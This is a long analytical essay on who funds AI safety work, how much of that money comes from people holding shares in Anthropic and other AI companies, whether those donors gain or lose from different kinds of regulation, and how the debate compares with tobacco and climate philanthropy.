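Sam Bankman-Fried, who has since gone to prison, made the largest early investment in Anthropic. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and funded several efforts to reduce the danger from AI. In 2022 he led Anthropic's second funding round, in which FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million raised. The other investors included two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as well as McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

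FTX collapsed later that year, and a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years for fraud. Mathews and Goldman report that the stake was sold in 2024 for $884 million and the money went towards repaying FTX's customers. No AI safety organisation now gets income from those shares. The collapse hurt charities that had been counting on FTX Foundation grants, and it has made the field more nervous about depending on one fortune.

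### Elon Musk

Musk has the biggest stake and the smallest known record of AI safety giving. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, eight years before he founded the AI company xAI. SpaceX, his rocket company, now owns xAI. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, he sold no shares and kept more than 82% of the votes, according to Bourgi's *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO*. The rise in SpaceX's share price made him the first trillionaire on paper. Only part of that fortune depends on AI, and no published figure shows how much.

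### What Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus

A company must publish a prospectus describing its finances, owners and risks before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published its prospectus in late October 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the only outside investors it identified as large shareholders were Amazon, with about 14.7% after the listing, and Google's parent company Alphabet, with about 13.7%. The prospectus did not have to name holders of less than 5% who were not selling.

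Neither Tallinn nor the couple's non-profit is on that list, so each presumably owns less than 5%. Their stakes could still be very large, since 5% is worth $75 billion. The seven co-founders sold all 23.6 million existing shares included in the offering, so Tallinn sold none of his there, although he may have sold some privately in earlier years.

The Anthropic founders' holdings are much clearer. The ownership table in Financial Express' *How much will Anthropic's 7 co-founders each pocket* lists between 232 and 244 million shares for each founder as of 30 September. The founders also share control of a special class of stock with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board, and its five trustees have no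 financial interest in the company.

Anthropic used about 94 pages of its IPO prospectus to describe risks. It warned that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too large to insure. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* also lists warnings about new bioweapons and about AI evolving beyond human understanding and control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought the company was still "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence that the dangers are real. But Anthropic did tell its investors about some of the harms that AI safety donors worry about.

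### The money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to a photo caption in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The shares, offered at $83, rose 17% on the first day, fell nearly 16% over the next three sessions and were just below the offer price on 26 November.

All seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Together they owned about 1.69 billion shares before the listing, worth about $140 billion at $83 a share, so the pledge comes to about $112 billion. The pledge is not legally binding. If they keep it, each will still have about $4 billion. So far each has sold about 1.4% of their shares, for roughly $280 million, and has not had to say what the money is for.

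The value of the founders' pledge has risen quickly. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each founder had a net worth of $3.7 billion. Two months later, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the combined pledge at $37.8 billion. By November the pledge was worth about three times as much, although the founders had not pledged anything more.

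On 18 October Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that will hold 5% of its shares. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued this stake at $100 billion if the company listed at $2 trillion, but at the actual price it is worth about $75 billion. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic and, unlike a foundation, doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University therefore told The New Indian Express that "transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does, and not to use its shares for lobbying or political giving. It also said that much of its AI safety research would continue inside the company and that the fund was for other kinds of giving, so the fund may pay for little AI safety work.

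Employees are the third source. Anthropic matches their donations of shares, and it once matched early employees' donations three to one. The company says about half of its 5,300 employees take part. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, though a buyback-style sale in February 2026 let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares.

Anthropic says the founders' pledge, the fund and the employees' part together make up about a fifth of its shares. Subtracting the pledge and the fund gives a rough estimate of the employees' part.

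| Source | Fraction of Anthropic | Value at $1.5 trillion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | About 7.5% | About $112 billion | A promise |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | About $75 billion | Announced; Anthropic will control it |
| Employees' gifts and matching | About 7.5%, by subtraction | About $110 billion | Partly given already |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit | 0.3% to 0.8% | $4 billion to $12 billion | Transferred in 2025 |

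Very little of this money has reached a charity yet, and nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and counts AI risk among its main causes. But the movement also supports malaria nets and animal welfare, and some employees will keep their money.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. Olson values this stake at about $130 billion at the current valuation, while The New Indian Express dates the same figure to OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier. That figure implies OpenAI is worth $500 billion, so it is probably out of date and too low. The foundation says one of its main areas is making society more resilient to AI, which overlaps with Coefficient Giving's work. Any grant it makes to an AI safety group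 therefore comes from an organisation that part-owns an AI company and chooses its board.

### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation. The candidates include Valerie Foushee, a member of Congress from North Carolina, and Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. Transformer, which reported the gift, also counted $401,250 in donations by Anthropic employees to campaigns supporting Bores, Foushee and two other candidates.

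This gift is more like Philip Morris's payments than anything Moskovitz or Tallinn has done, because the money came from a company whose industry the candidates want to regulate. But Philip Morris wrote its foundation's purpose into a contract, while Transformer reported no sign that Anthropic controls how Public First Action spends its money. The gift was also public, and tiny for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The promise to keep politics out of the Public Benefit Fund covers only the fund's shares, so Anthropic can still make political gifts from the rest of its money.

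Even news coverage of these gifts partly depends on them. Transformer disclosed in its article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

### Donors without a known stake

Some AI safety money comes from people with no known shares in an AI company. The best-known example is Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. Governments also pay for AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries, although Berger told Smith that the institutes have had trouble keeping staff. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies and announced $71 million in new commitments over six months this year.

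Other money passes through organisations that advise donors, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation. These organisations pool gifts from many people, whose holdings are mostly unknown.

Almost every rich donor has some stake in AI. Amazon and Alphabet together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, and both are in every broad stock market fund, so a donor with an ordinary retirement account owns a tiny indirect stake in Anthropic. These stakes matter little, because one AI company's success or failure changes a diversified investor's wealth only slightly. But a stake might affect the judgment of donors who have much of their fortune, or of their grant budget, in one company.

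### How much AI safety funding comes from shareholders

No public figure exists for the share of AI safety funding that comes from people who own stakes in AI companies. No database covers the whole field, and Coefficient Giving's $2 billion for this year includes malaria, animals and many other causes. In an October 2025 post, Coefficient Giving acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to join in, but Transformer's account of the post gives no percentage.

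A rough estimate can start by assuming that Tallinn gives $80 million a year, twice the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 list, because he says the list is missing about half of his giving. Donors without a stake can be assumed to give $142 million a year, METR's recent rate of new commitments. The main unknown is Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending. It gave $36 million to a single AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, in November 2025, so its yearly total is probably at least $100 million and could be several times that.

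| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants per year | From holders of AI shares, counting Moskovitz and Tuna | Counting only Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 56% | 25% |
| $200 million | 66% | 19% |
| $400 million | 77% | 13% |

The table's assumptions are crude. The figures come from different years, and not all of Tallinn's grants are for AI. The table counts all of METR's money as coming from donors without stakes in AI companies, which understates the share from donors with stakes. It also leaves out Buterin, governments and smaller donors, which overstates that share. It treats everything Coefficient Giving spends as the couple's money, although other donors now contribute some of it.

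Even so, holders of AI shares probably supply more than half of the field's philanthropic money if Moskovitz and Tuna count as holders. If they don't, because a non-profit now owns their shares, the figure drops to a quarter or less. Most of the couple's giving came from Facebook, not Anthropic, so very little of the money in the table is profit from selling Anthropic shares. That will change if Anthropic's staff start to give in 2027. If 10% were spent each year, the employees' part alone would provide about $11 billion annually. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the resulting $1.1 billion would be well above the roughly $620 million assumed for all donors together in the table's last row.

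## Whether AI safety donors gain or lose from regulation

If Anthropic shares become a main source of money for AI safety work, it matters whether those shares rise or fall when the campaigners succeed. Some critics say the donors profit from alarm about AI. Some people with a stake in AI companies reply that the policies they support would cost them money. Other critics, including several inside the AI safety movement, think owning shares makes donors too gentle with the companies. These claims conflict if they are about the same policy, but each could be right about a different one.

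The dispute intensified in September 2026. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). The following weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading AI companies to slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. He named METR as an example, and critics began asking who funds it.

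### Bass's claim about one pool of shares

On 14 September the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) called for Congress to investigate what he called the Anthropic Network. Protos, which reported his post without checking its claims, said it had drawn nearly five million views. Bass wrote that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock, now worth more than $7.7 billion, into Good Ventures, where it made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He said Good Ventures pays for nearly all of the network, including METR and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which he accused of placing "AI Doom" articles in outlets such as Time and The Verge. Bass argued that these groups therefore need Anthropic to survive and get richer as it grows. He claimed that the extra money lets them spread more alarm about AI, which makes Anthropic's models sound powerful and prepares the public for rules that suit the company.

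It is not publicly known whether Good Ventures owns the shares. Bass also seems to have treated Forbes' upper limit for the holding as its actual size, since his $7.7 billion is almost exactly 0.8% of Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion.

Bass was closer to the truth about Tarbell, which acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says its donors do not control its reporting. METR is a weaker example, since it refuses money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. Bass was wrong to treat all this as Anthropic's money, because most of what Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given came from their Facebook wealth.

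Even if he were right about who pays whom, his loop would also need alarm about AI to make Anthropic more valuable. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) described three versions of this idea: the warnings advertise the product, because an AI that could kill everyone must be clever enough for office work; they distract people from smaller harms that AI already does; or they persuade governments to trust only a few big companies with the technology. Alexander replied, among other things, that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

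Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start a technology think tank at Georgetown University in 2019, two years before Moskovitz bought any Anthropic shares, and Tallinn was worried about AI even earlier. The shares therefore can't have caused the donors' original concern, although they could still affect which policies the donors support now.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi says that AI companies, Anthropic especially, discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and argues that they would not do this if they were using fear as marketing. This is only suggestive, since a company can welcome a warning from its chief executive and dislike the same warning from an unhappy engineer.

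Supporters of the AI industry disagree about whether alarm is good for business. In August the investor Gavin Baker complained on the podcast "All In" that Amodei had turned the public against AI and made it harder to build data centres. One of the podcast's hosts, David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of using the same fear to shut out competitors, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Both could be right, because alarm might shrink the market for AI while giving Anthropic, which has a reputation for care, a larger share of it. Anthropic's owners would then gain only if the larger share outweighed the smaller market.

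Anthropic's value rose by about 55% between May and its listing in November, when alarm about AI was the loudest it had been so far. But its annualized revenue also grew 38% in about three months, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by the middle of August. That growth gave investors reason to pay more even without the alarm.

### "No personal benefit"

In 2023 Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go "back into our philanthropic work", and in 2026 he said that the shares were all in a foundation and brought him no personal benefit. If the transfer is complete and permanent, he can't spend the gains on himself, which answers the charge that he funds AI safety to get richer.

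Bass's accusation, however, was mostly about the organisations that receive the money, whose budgets can rise with the share price even if Moskovitz himself receives none of it. A private foundation in the United States must generally pay out about 5% of its assets each year. If the couple's non-profit does the same, a holding of $4 billion to $12 billion would supply $200 million to $600 million a year. Coefficient Giving expected to give $2 billion in 2026, so the shares could fund 10% to 30% of a budget that size. If Anthropic's share price halved, the yearly amount would fall by $100 million to $300 million.

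That is a real dependence, but it would not cripple or kill the grantees, as Bass predicted.

Alexander Berger replied that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. This matters only if the non-profit that holds them spends its money on other things. If its returns pay for the same grants, the grant budget depends on the share price whichever organisation holds the shares. Outsiders can't tell which is the case.

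### The case that audits favour large companies

Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, made a more precise argument in Townhall later that month. He reasoned that an audit costs about the same for any company, so a large company can absorb the cost but a start-up may not be able to. Legal liability for harm grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more. Amodei asked Congress for transparency and outside audits, and his essay did not mention product liability. Erickson concluded that Anthropic wants the rules that hurt its competitors, and added that the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding its regulation.

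This is the kind of evidence that Yandle's work on bootleggers suggests looking for, because it concerns the details of the rule. Erickson was less careful elsewhere, writing that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first funding round, when it was Tallinn. He also disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had written nearly the whole column after he asked it to pull the threads together, and had concluded that they looked like a campaign for regulatory capture. Claude's opinion adds no evidence to the facts it was given.

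Amodei had already replied to the same charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. These limits protect a start-up that stays small, but one that grows into a serious competitor will eventually cross the threshold and have to pay for audits just as it begins to threaten Anthropic.

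Erickson also noted that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's resignation belonged to people who run groups that Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund supports. *Follow the Power*, from the pseudonymous newsletter Amuse on X, lists some of the sums the fund recommended in 2025, including $516,000 for Encode AI, which helped shape AI legislation in California, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. If his money helped spread the accusation, he was paying for an attack on a company in which he owned billions of dollars of shares. Critics who see this as a plot to enrich him must therefore believe that the attack was good for the company.

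The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) tries to trace a donor's money to a policy. Jason Matheny, the first director of the Georgetown think tank, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan, one of his former staff. Buchanan played an important part in designing the limits on selling advanced computer chips to China. Open Philanthropy had given the think tank $97 million. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which asked the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the limits.

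Limits on chip exports probably favour Anthropic, because they slow its Chinese competitors and barely hurt it. But Open Philanthropy began funding the think tank before Anthropic existed, and the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so the donors weren't paying for his time in the White House. Buchanan said he answered only to the president and senior staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them. In September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made the same charge against organisations that warn the public about AI.

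In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) investigated the accusers. He collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Much of the posting came from accounts linked to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups funded by the AI industry. Johnston admitted that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too, but he thought "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

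His method can show who posted but not whether they coordinated, and he found heavy posters with no known ties to the industry. It also doesn't rebut Bass's argument, because the couple's shares would affect the size of their grants even if every accuser worked for a competitor of Anthropic.

### Donors who say they would lose money

Holden Karnofsky made the strongest claim of this kind when he was leaving Open Philanthropy to work on policy. Someone asked about his wife's shares in Anthropic and guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI. He replied that the world would pause if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it had any effect.

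He said he could not claim to be neutral while married to the company's president, so he thought it would make little difference if his wife sold her shares. She had no immediate plan to sell them all, partly because they carry important voting rights. He asked people to judge his arguments on their merits and decide how much to discount them.

An argument against one's own interest deserves some extra trust, but the words "if any effect" matter here, because supporting a pause that no government is about to order costs an owner nothing. The evidence would be stronger if Karnofsky had worked for a rule that had a good chance of passing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Karnofsky works on. Dropping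 it was probably good for the shares, but that isn't evidence of what Karnofsky himself wanted.

Tallinn doesn't claim to be acting against his interest. His policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety depends on the idea that his investments make little difference to the companies. A critic told him that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without him and Moskovitz, and that people worried about AI should have agreed not to help launch another such company. Tallinn answered that venture capitalists would have supplied the same money, perhaps on better terms, and that the founders preferred investors who cared less about profit. He acknowledged that having safety-minded investors may have helped the company recruit its first staff.

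The computer scientist Wei Dai declined an offer to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn said the worry about signalling approval had made him hesitate too, but that he could not see that the world would be clearly better if he had refused.

He concedes to critics that the objection is fair if many people like him follow the same policy, and this hurts his case more than it seems to. Any one investor can say that someone else would have provided the money, but if all the people who worry most about AI invest on that reasoning, an AI company gets their approval as well as their money, and venture capitalists couldn't have given it that approval.

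Tallinn had said that AI safety needs his money most if AI progresses quickly, but he also admitted that in that case he might not be able to sell his shares in time to give the money away. Anthropic's listing should help once he is free to sell.

The best evidence that Tallinn is willing to lose money is his list of grant priorities, which has included legal liability, certificates for data centres, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. Nearly all of these would make AI companies less valuable.

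### Critics who think the donors are too soft

That list did not satisfy the critic who had questioned Tallinn's investment. The critic told him that his priorities would put little or no real pressure on AI companies, because the proposals were complicated and companies could find loopholes in them or use them as cover. The critic suggested funding local coalitions that try to stop the construction of huge data centres. Tallinn thanked the critic and passed the comments to the people rewriting the list.

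Early in 2026 another critic made a more general argument in a post for fellow effective altruists. Anthropic's employees will soon have a great deal to give away, and the critic expected them to support evaluations and research compatible with Anthropic carrying on, and to neglect groups that want it to stop. The reasons given were that they share a social circle and a financial interest in the company, and often take advice about giving from the same places. This could happen without anyone giving orders, even if every donor were sincere. The critic compared it to drug companies paying for doctors' education, which tends to favour their products even when nobody lies.

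The author admitted that the employees may disagree with one another more than the argument assumes, and offered predictions to test it. Within five years, money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40% of AI safety funding, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest. METR would also grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it found government or other outside funding. METR's $71 million in new commitments over six months doesn't look like slow growth, but most of the employees' money has not arrived yet.

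A similar complaint came from people outside effective altruism. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute. This non-profit places technology experts in congressional offices and federal agencies and pays their salaries. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, which monitors the federal government, said that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their funders might gain. He described the arrangement as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no particular policy goals and did not direct fellows to particular offices.

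Stretton's rule applies whether the funder stands to gain or lose. The researcher Deborah Raji feared that attention to extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Rules on those subjects would cost AI companies money immediately, so a donor who owns shares in them could prefer to focus on the more distant danger of extinction without realizing why.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, called the idea that money motivated its funders or grantees "misguided". He also confirmed that Luke Muehlhauser, its senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, was at the same time one of Anthropic's four board members. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. But a director owes loyalty to the company, and the Institute of Medicine's definition of a secondary interest includes more than money.

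The strongest evidence against the softness theory came in November 2026. The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a joint statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself. The group had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, also signed. Even The Dossier conceded, in a hostile article titled *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, that the movement had split over Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with Bass's account of a single network.

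The Center for AI Safety also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York. Tallinn's fund was supporting Encode AI, which worked on legislation in California. If Anthropic, which he partly owned, was resisting the same legislation, that would be strong evidence of his sincerity, but it isn't clear that both were working on the same bill.

The statement is weaker evidence about groups that depend on Anthropic's money today, since the Open Philanthropy grant was four years old. Some signatories may also have had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

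### How the answer changes with the policy

In these arguments, "regulation" covers rules that would affect an owner very differently. In the model of market size and market share, an owner gains only if a rise in the company's share more than makes up for any fall in market size. The figures below are again illustrative and start from a $10 billion holding in a large AI company.

| Policy | Fall in the market (*a*) | Change in the company's share (*b*) | Gain or loss |
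|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of every AI developer | 1% | +5% | +$0.4 billion |
| Audits of the largest developers only | 1% | −1% | −$0.2 billion |
| Licences for every developer | 10% | +20% | +$0.8 billion |
| Licences for the largest developers only | 5% | −5% | −$1 billion |
| Legal liability for harm | 10% | none | −$1 billion |
| A slowdown that binds every developer | 30% | +10% | −$2.3 billion |
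| A slowdown among the leading companies only | 20% | −20% | −$3.6 billion |

Audits are cheap compared with a large company's revenue, so whether the company gains or loses from required audits depends almost entirely on whether small competitors have to pay for them too. Erickson assumed that they do, and Amodei said that his proposals exempt them. Either way, the sums are too small to be a good explanation for why donors give away hundreds of millions of dollars.

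The profit theory is more plausible for licences. In 2023 Raji told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, and that it would entrench them. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources and so help start-ups. They disagreed about who would need a licence, which determines whether the company's market share rises or falls.

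Some people funded by Open Philanthropy pushed for licences. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of another donor's network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research that month. Alstott asked the recipients to keep the document off the internet. A RAND spokesman said this was because it was not final, and that the grants had no effect on RAND's advice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licences because they looked like "picking winners", so at least one person with a large stake in the company did not want the advantage that licences would supposedly give it.

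Liability is nearly a pure loss, because each company pays roughly in proportion to its sales. A safer company would pay less and might win customers, but in the example it would need an 11% rise in its market share to break even. Small companies might gain an advantage, since a firm with no money can't pay large damages. Erickson was right that liability would cost Anthropic, so it is significant that liability is among Tallinn's priorities.

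A slowdown costs owners the most, since investors value AI companies mainly for their future growth. If the market shrank by 30%, the company would have to raise its share by 43% to recover. AI companies spend enormous sums trying to stay ahead of each other, and the model leaves out what they would all save by agreeing to slow down together. Sacks had this in mind when he accused Amodei of wanting to "form a cartel". The savings would have to be very large to make up for such a drop in sales, but that is plausible for companies that have lost money in most years.

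A donor who supports audits or licences for everyone may therefore gain from them, and one who supports liability or a slowdown probably loses.

### Lonsdale and Coxon

Owning shares in Anthropic doesn't always lead people to support AI regulation. In September, Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and runs the investment firm 8VC, said that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could create an oligopoly with control over policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He also said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic. He opposes the rules even though he believes they would entrench a company he partly owns.

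By Karnofsky's standard, Lonsdale deserves credit for arguing against his own interest as an investor in Anthropic. But strict AI rules might hurt two of his other investments, Palantir and the military technology company Anduril, which his firm backs, so his argument could serve his interests overall.

Coxon's case is clearer. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before their shares are theirs to keep. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could gain if customers left Anthropic. But he accused both companies, and a general slowdown would lower the value of those shares.

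His critics had other objections. He had received a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, according to Erickson. Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had been trying to arrange an interview for him the day after he resigned, although he had told Fox News that he had not worked with third parties, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Neither he nor the firm immediately replied to Pirate Wires. If the report is accurate, his answer to Fox News was misleading and critics could fairly accuse him of astroturfing for hiding professional help, but he still gave up his shares.

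People at the same company also disagree. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. Greg Brockman, its president, co-founded Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against candidates who want AI regulation. You evidently can't infer much about which rules someone supports from their stake in an AI company, but a stake is still a reason to check.

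### Stakes on the other side

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in technology companies, founded Leading the Future with Brockman. Jensen Huang, who has become a leading opponent of a slowdown, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to most AI companies. Their interest is easier to see than the safety donors' because they have money in AI and want fewer rules for it. Brockman might gain from a licensing law that shut out OpenAI's smaller competitors, but an investor in start-ups would usually lose from one.

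There is also some evidence of concealment. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 people on X who had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, including defences of chip sales and attacks on "AI doomers". The investigators inferred most of the payments from the pattern of the posts. Most of the posts did not mention payment, but one did, and it named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz that does not have to reveal its donors.

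This seems to revive the industry-spending defence, which requires the other side to spend more, act from self-interest and hide it. The self-interest is clear, and some concealment is likely. Total spending is hard to compare because neither side publishes full figures.

AI safety donors can't keep their money separate from the AI industry's the way Bloomberg could with tobacco. Brockman's shares are in OpenAI and Tallinn's are in Anthropic, its closest competitor, so a voter who dislikes AI money in politics has a reason to distrust both. When Anthropic gives $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, and the founders of Leading the Future pay to defeat such candidates, a sceptic may see two parts of one industry fighting over how it will be regulated.

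Safety donors can still use a narrower version of the defence, which is that they ask for policies that would cost them money while their opponents ask for policies that would enrich themselves. The claim about safety donors is true for liability and most kinds of slowdown. It isn't clearly true for audits or licences that apply to every developer, and it is probably false for chip exports.

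## How strong the evidence of harm is, and who paid for it

A donor who asks for costly rules still has to convince people that AI is dangerous enough to need them. Campaigners against smoking could largely skip the argument about motives by pointing to the evidence of harm. AI safety donors can do the same for some harms, such as fraud and computer break-ins, but the evidence for the worst harms they warn about is much thinner, and they paid for a good deal of it themselves.

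### What scientists knew when the donors arrived

In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that hospital patients with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. They then followed about 40,000 British doctors and found that the death rate from lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes the doctors smoked. The Medical Research Council, a public body, supported the work. In the United States the American Cancer Society, a charity that relied on public donations, followed nearly 190,000 men and got similar results.

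The Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The government had let the tobacco industry object to proposed members, which made the conclusion harder to dismiss. The Surgeon General's 1986 report concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation started its tobacco programme in 1991, so its shares in Johnson & Johnson can't have influenced either conclusion.

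Governments set up and pay for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published climate research every few years. In 2007 its scientists judged it "very likely", meaning a probability above 90%, that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. They raised this to "extremely likely", or above 95%, in 2013, and in 2021 they called human influence on the warming "unequivocal". Bloomberg first gave to the campaign against coal in 2011, when the panel's rating was still "very likely".

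Elon Musk gave his $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017. The case for worrying was then mostly arguments about how machines more capable than people might behave, and no such machine existed to test those arguments. Alexander Berger told Smith that his organisation had thought of AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". That is a respectable reason to give money, but it is not a claim that independent science has proven the harm.

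| Harm | When the main donors arrived | What independent science supported by then |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1991 | Smoking causes lung cancer (1964) |
| Passive smoking | 1994 | It causes some lung cancer in non-smokers (1986), but the size was in dispute |
| Climate change | 2011 | Human activity "very likely" caused most of the warming |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2015 to 2017 | Theoretical arguments |

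The anti-smoking donors mostly paid people to act on existing findings, while AI safety donors also had to pay for much of the research. Somebody has to study a danger before the evidence is conclusive, and Berger argues that governments move too slowly to do it. But relying on donors means that many of the people who judge how dangerous AI is depend on money from people who were already worried about it.

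### Passive smoking and the tobacco industry's reviewers

Research on passive smoking gives some idea of how money can influence debate while a question is still open. On 20 June 1986 The Times of London ran the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger" over a study that it said involved more than 12,000 people. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, pointed out that the lung cancer result came from only 47 married non-smokers with the disease. Non-smokers married to smokers had about 1.1 times the risk of other married non-smokers, but with so few patients the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.5 to 2.4. The study could therefore neither show an effect nor rule out a large one. Within three days, the industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council was using the Times article.

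Lee (1986), who co-wrote the study, answered in a letter, also titled *Passive smoking*, that he had considered all the evidence and that any effect was "at most small, and may not exist at all". *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986) estimated that passive smoking raised the risk of lung cancer by between 20% and 50%, and noted that Lee and his colleagues had calculated an average of about 30% from all published studies. The two sides had similar numbers but interpreted them differently. Lee's paper mentioned only biases that would make passive smoking look more harmful than it was, while Peto and Doll said that bias could also make it look less harmful.

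Lee published a book on environmental tobacco smoke in 1992. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, complained that the book did not disclose Lee's consultancy for the tobacco industry. Law put the lung cancer risk from environmental smoke at the equivalent of smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day. An effect that small is hard to measure, so conclusions about it depend a lot on the judgment of whoever reviews the studies.

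Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, measured how closely authors' conclusions about the harm of passive smoking tracked their ties to the tobacco industry. They collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors graded the quality of the reviews without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written each review. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined activities it sponsored.

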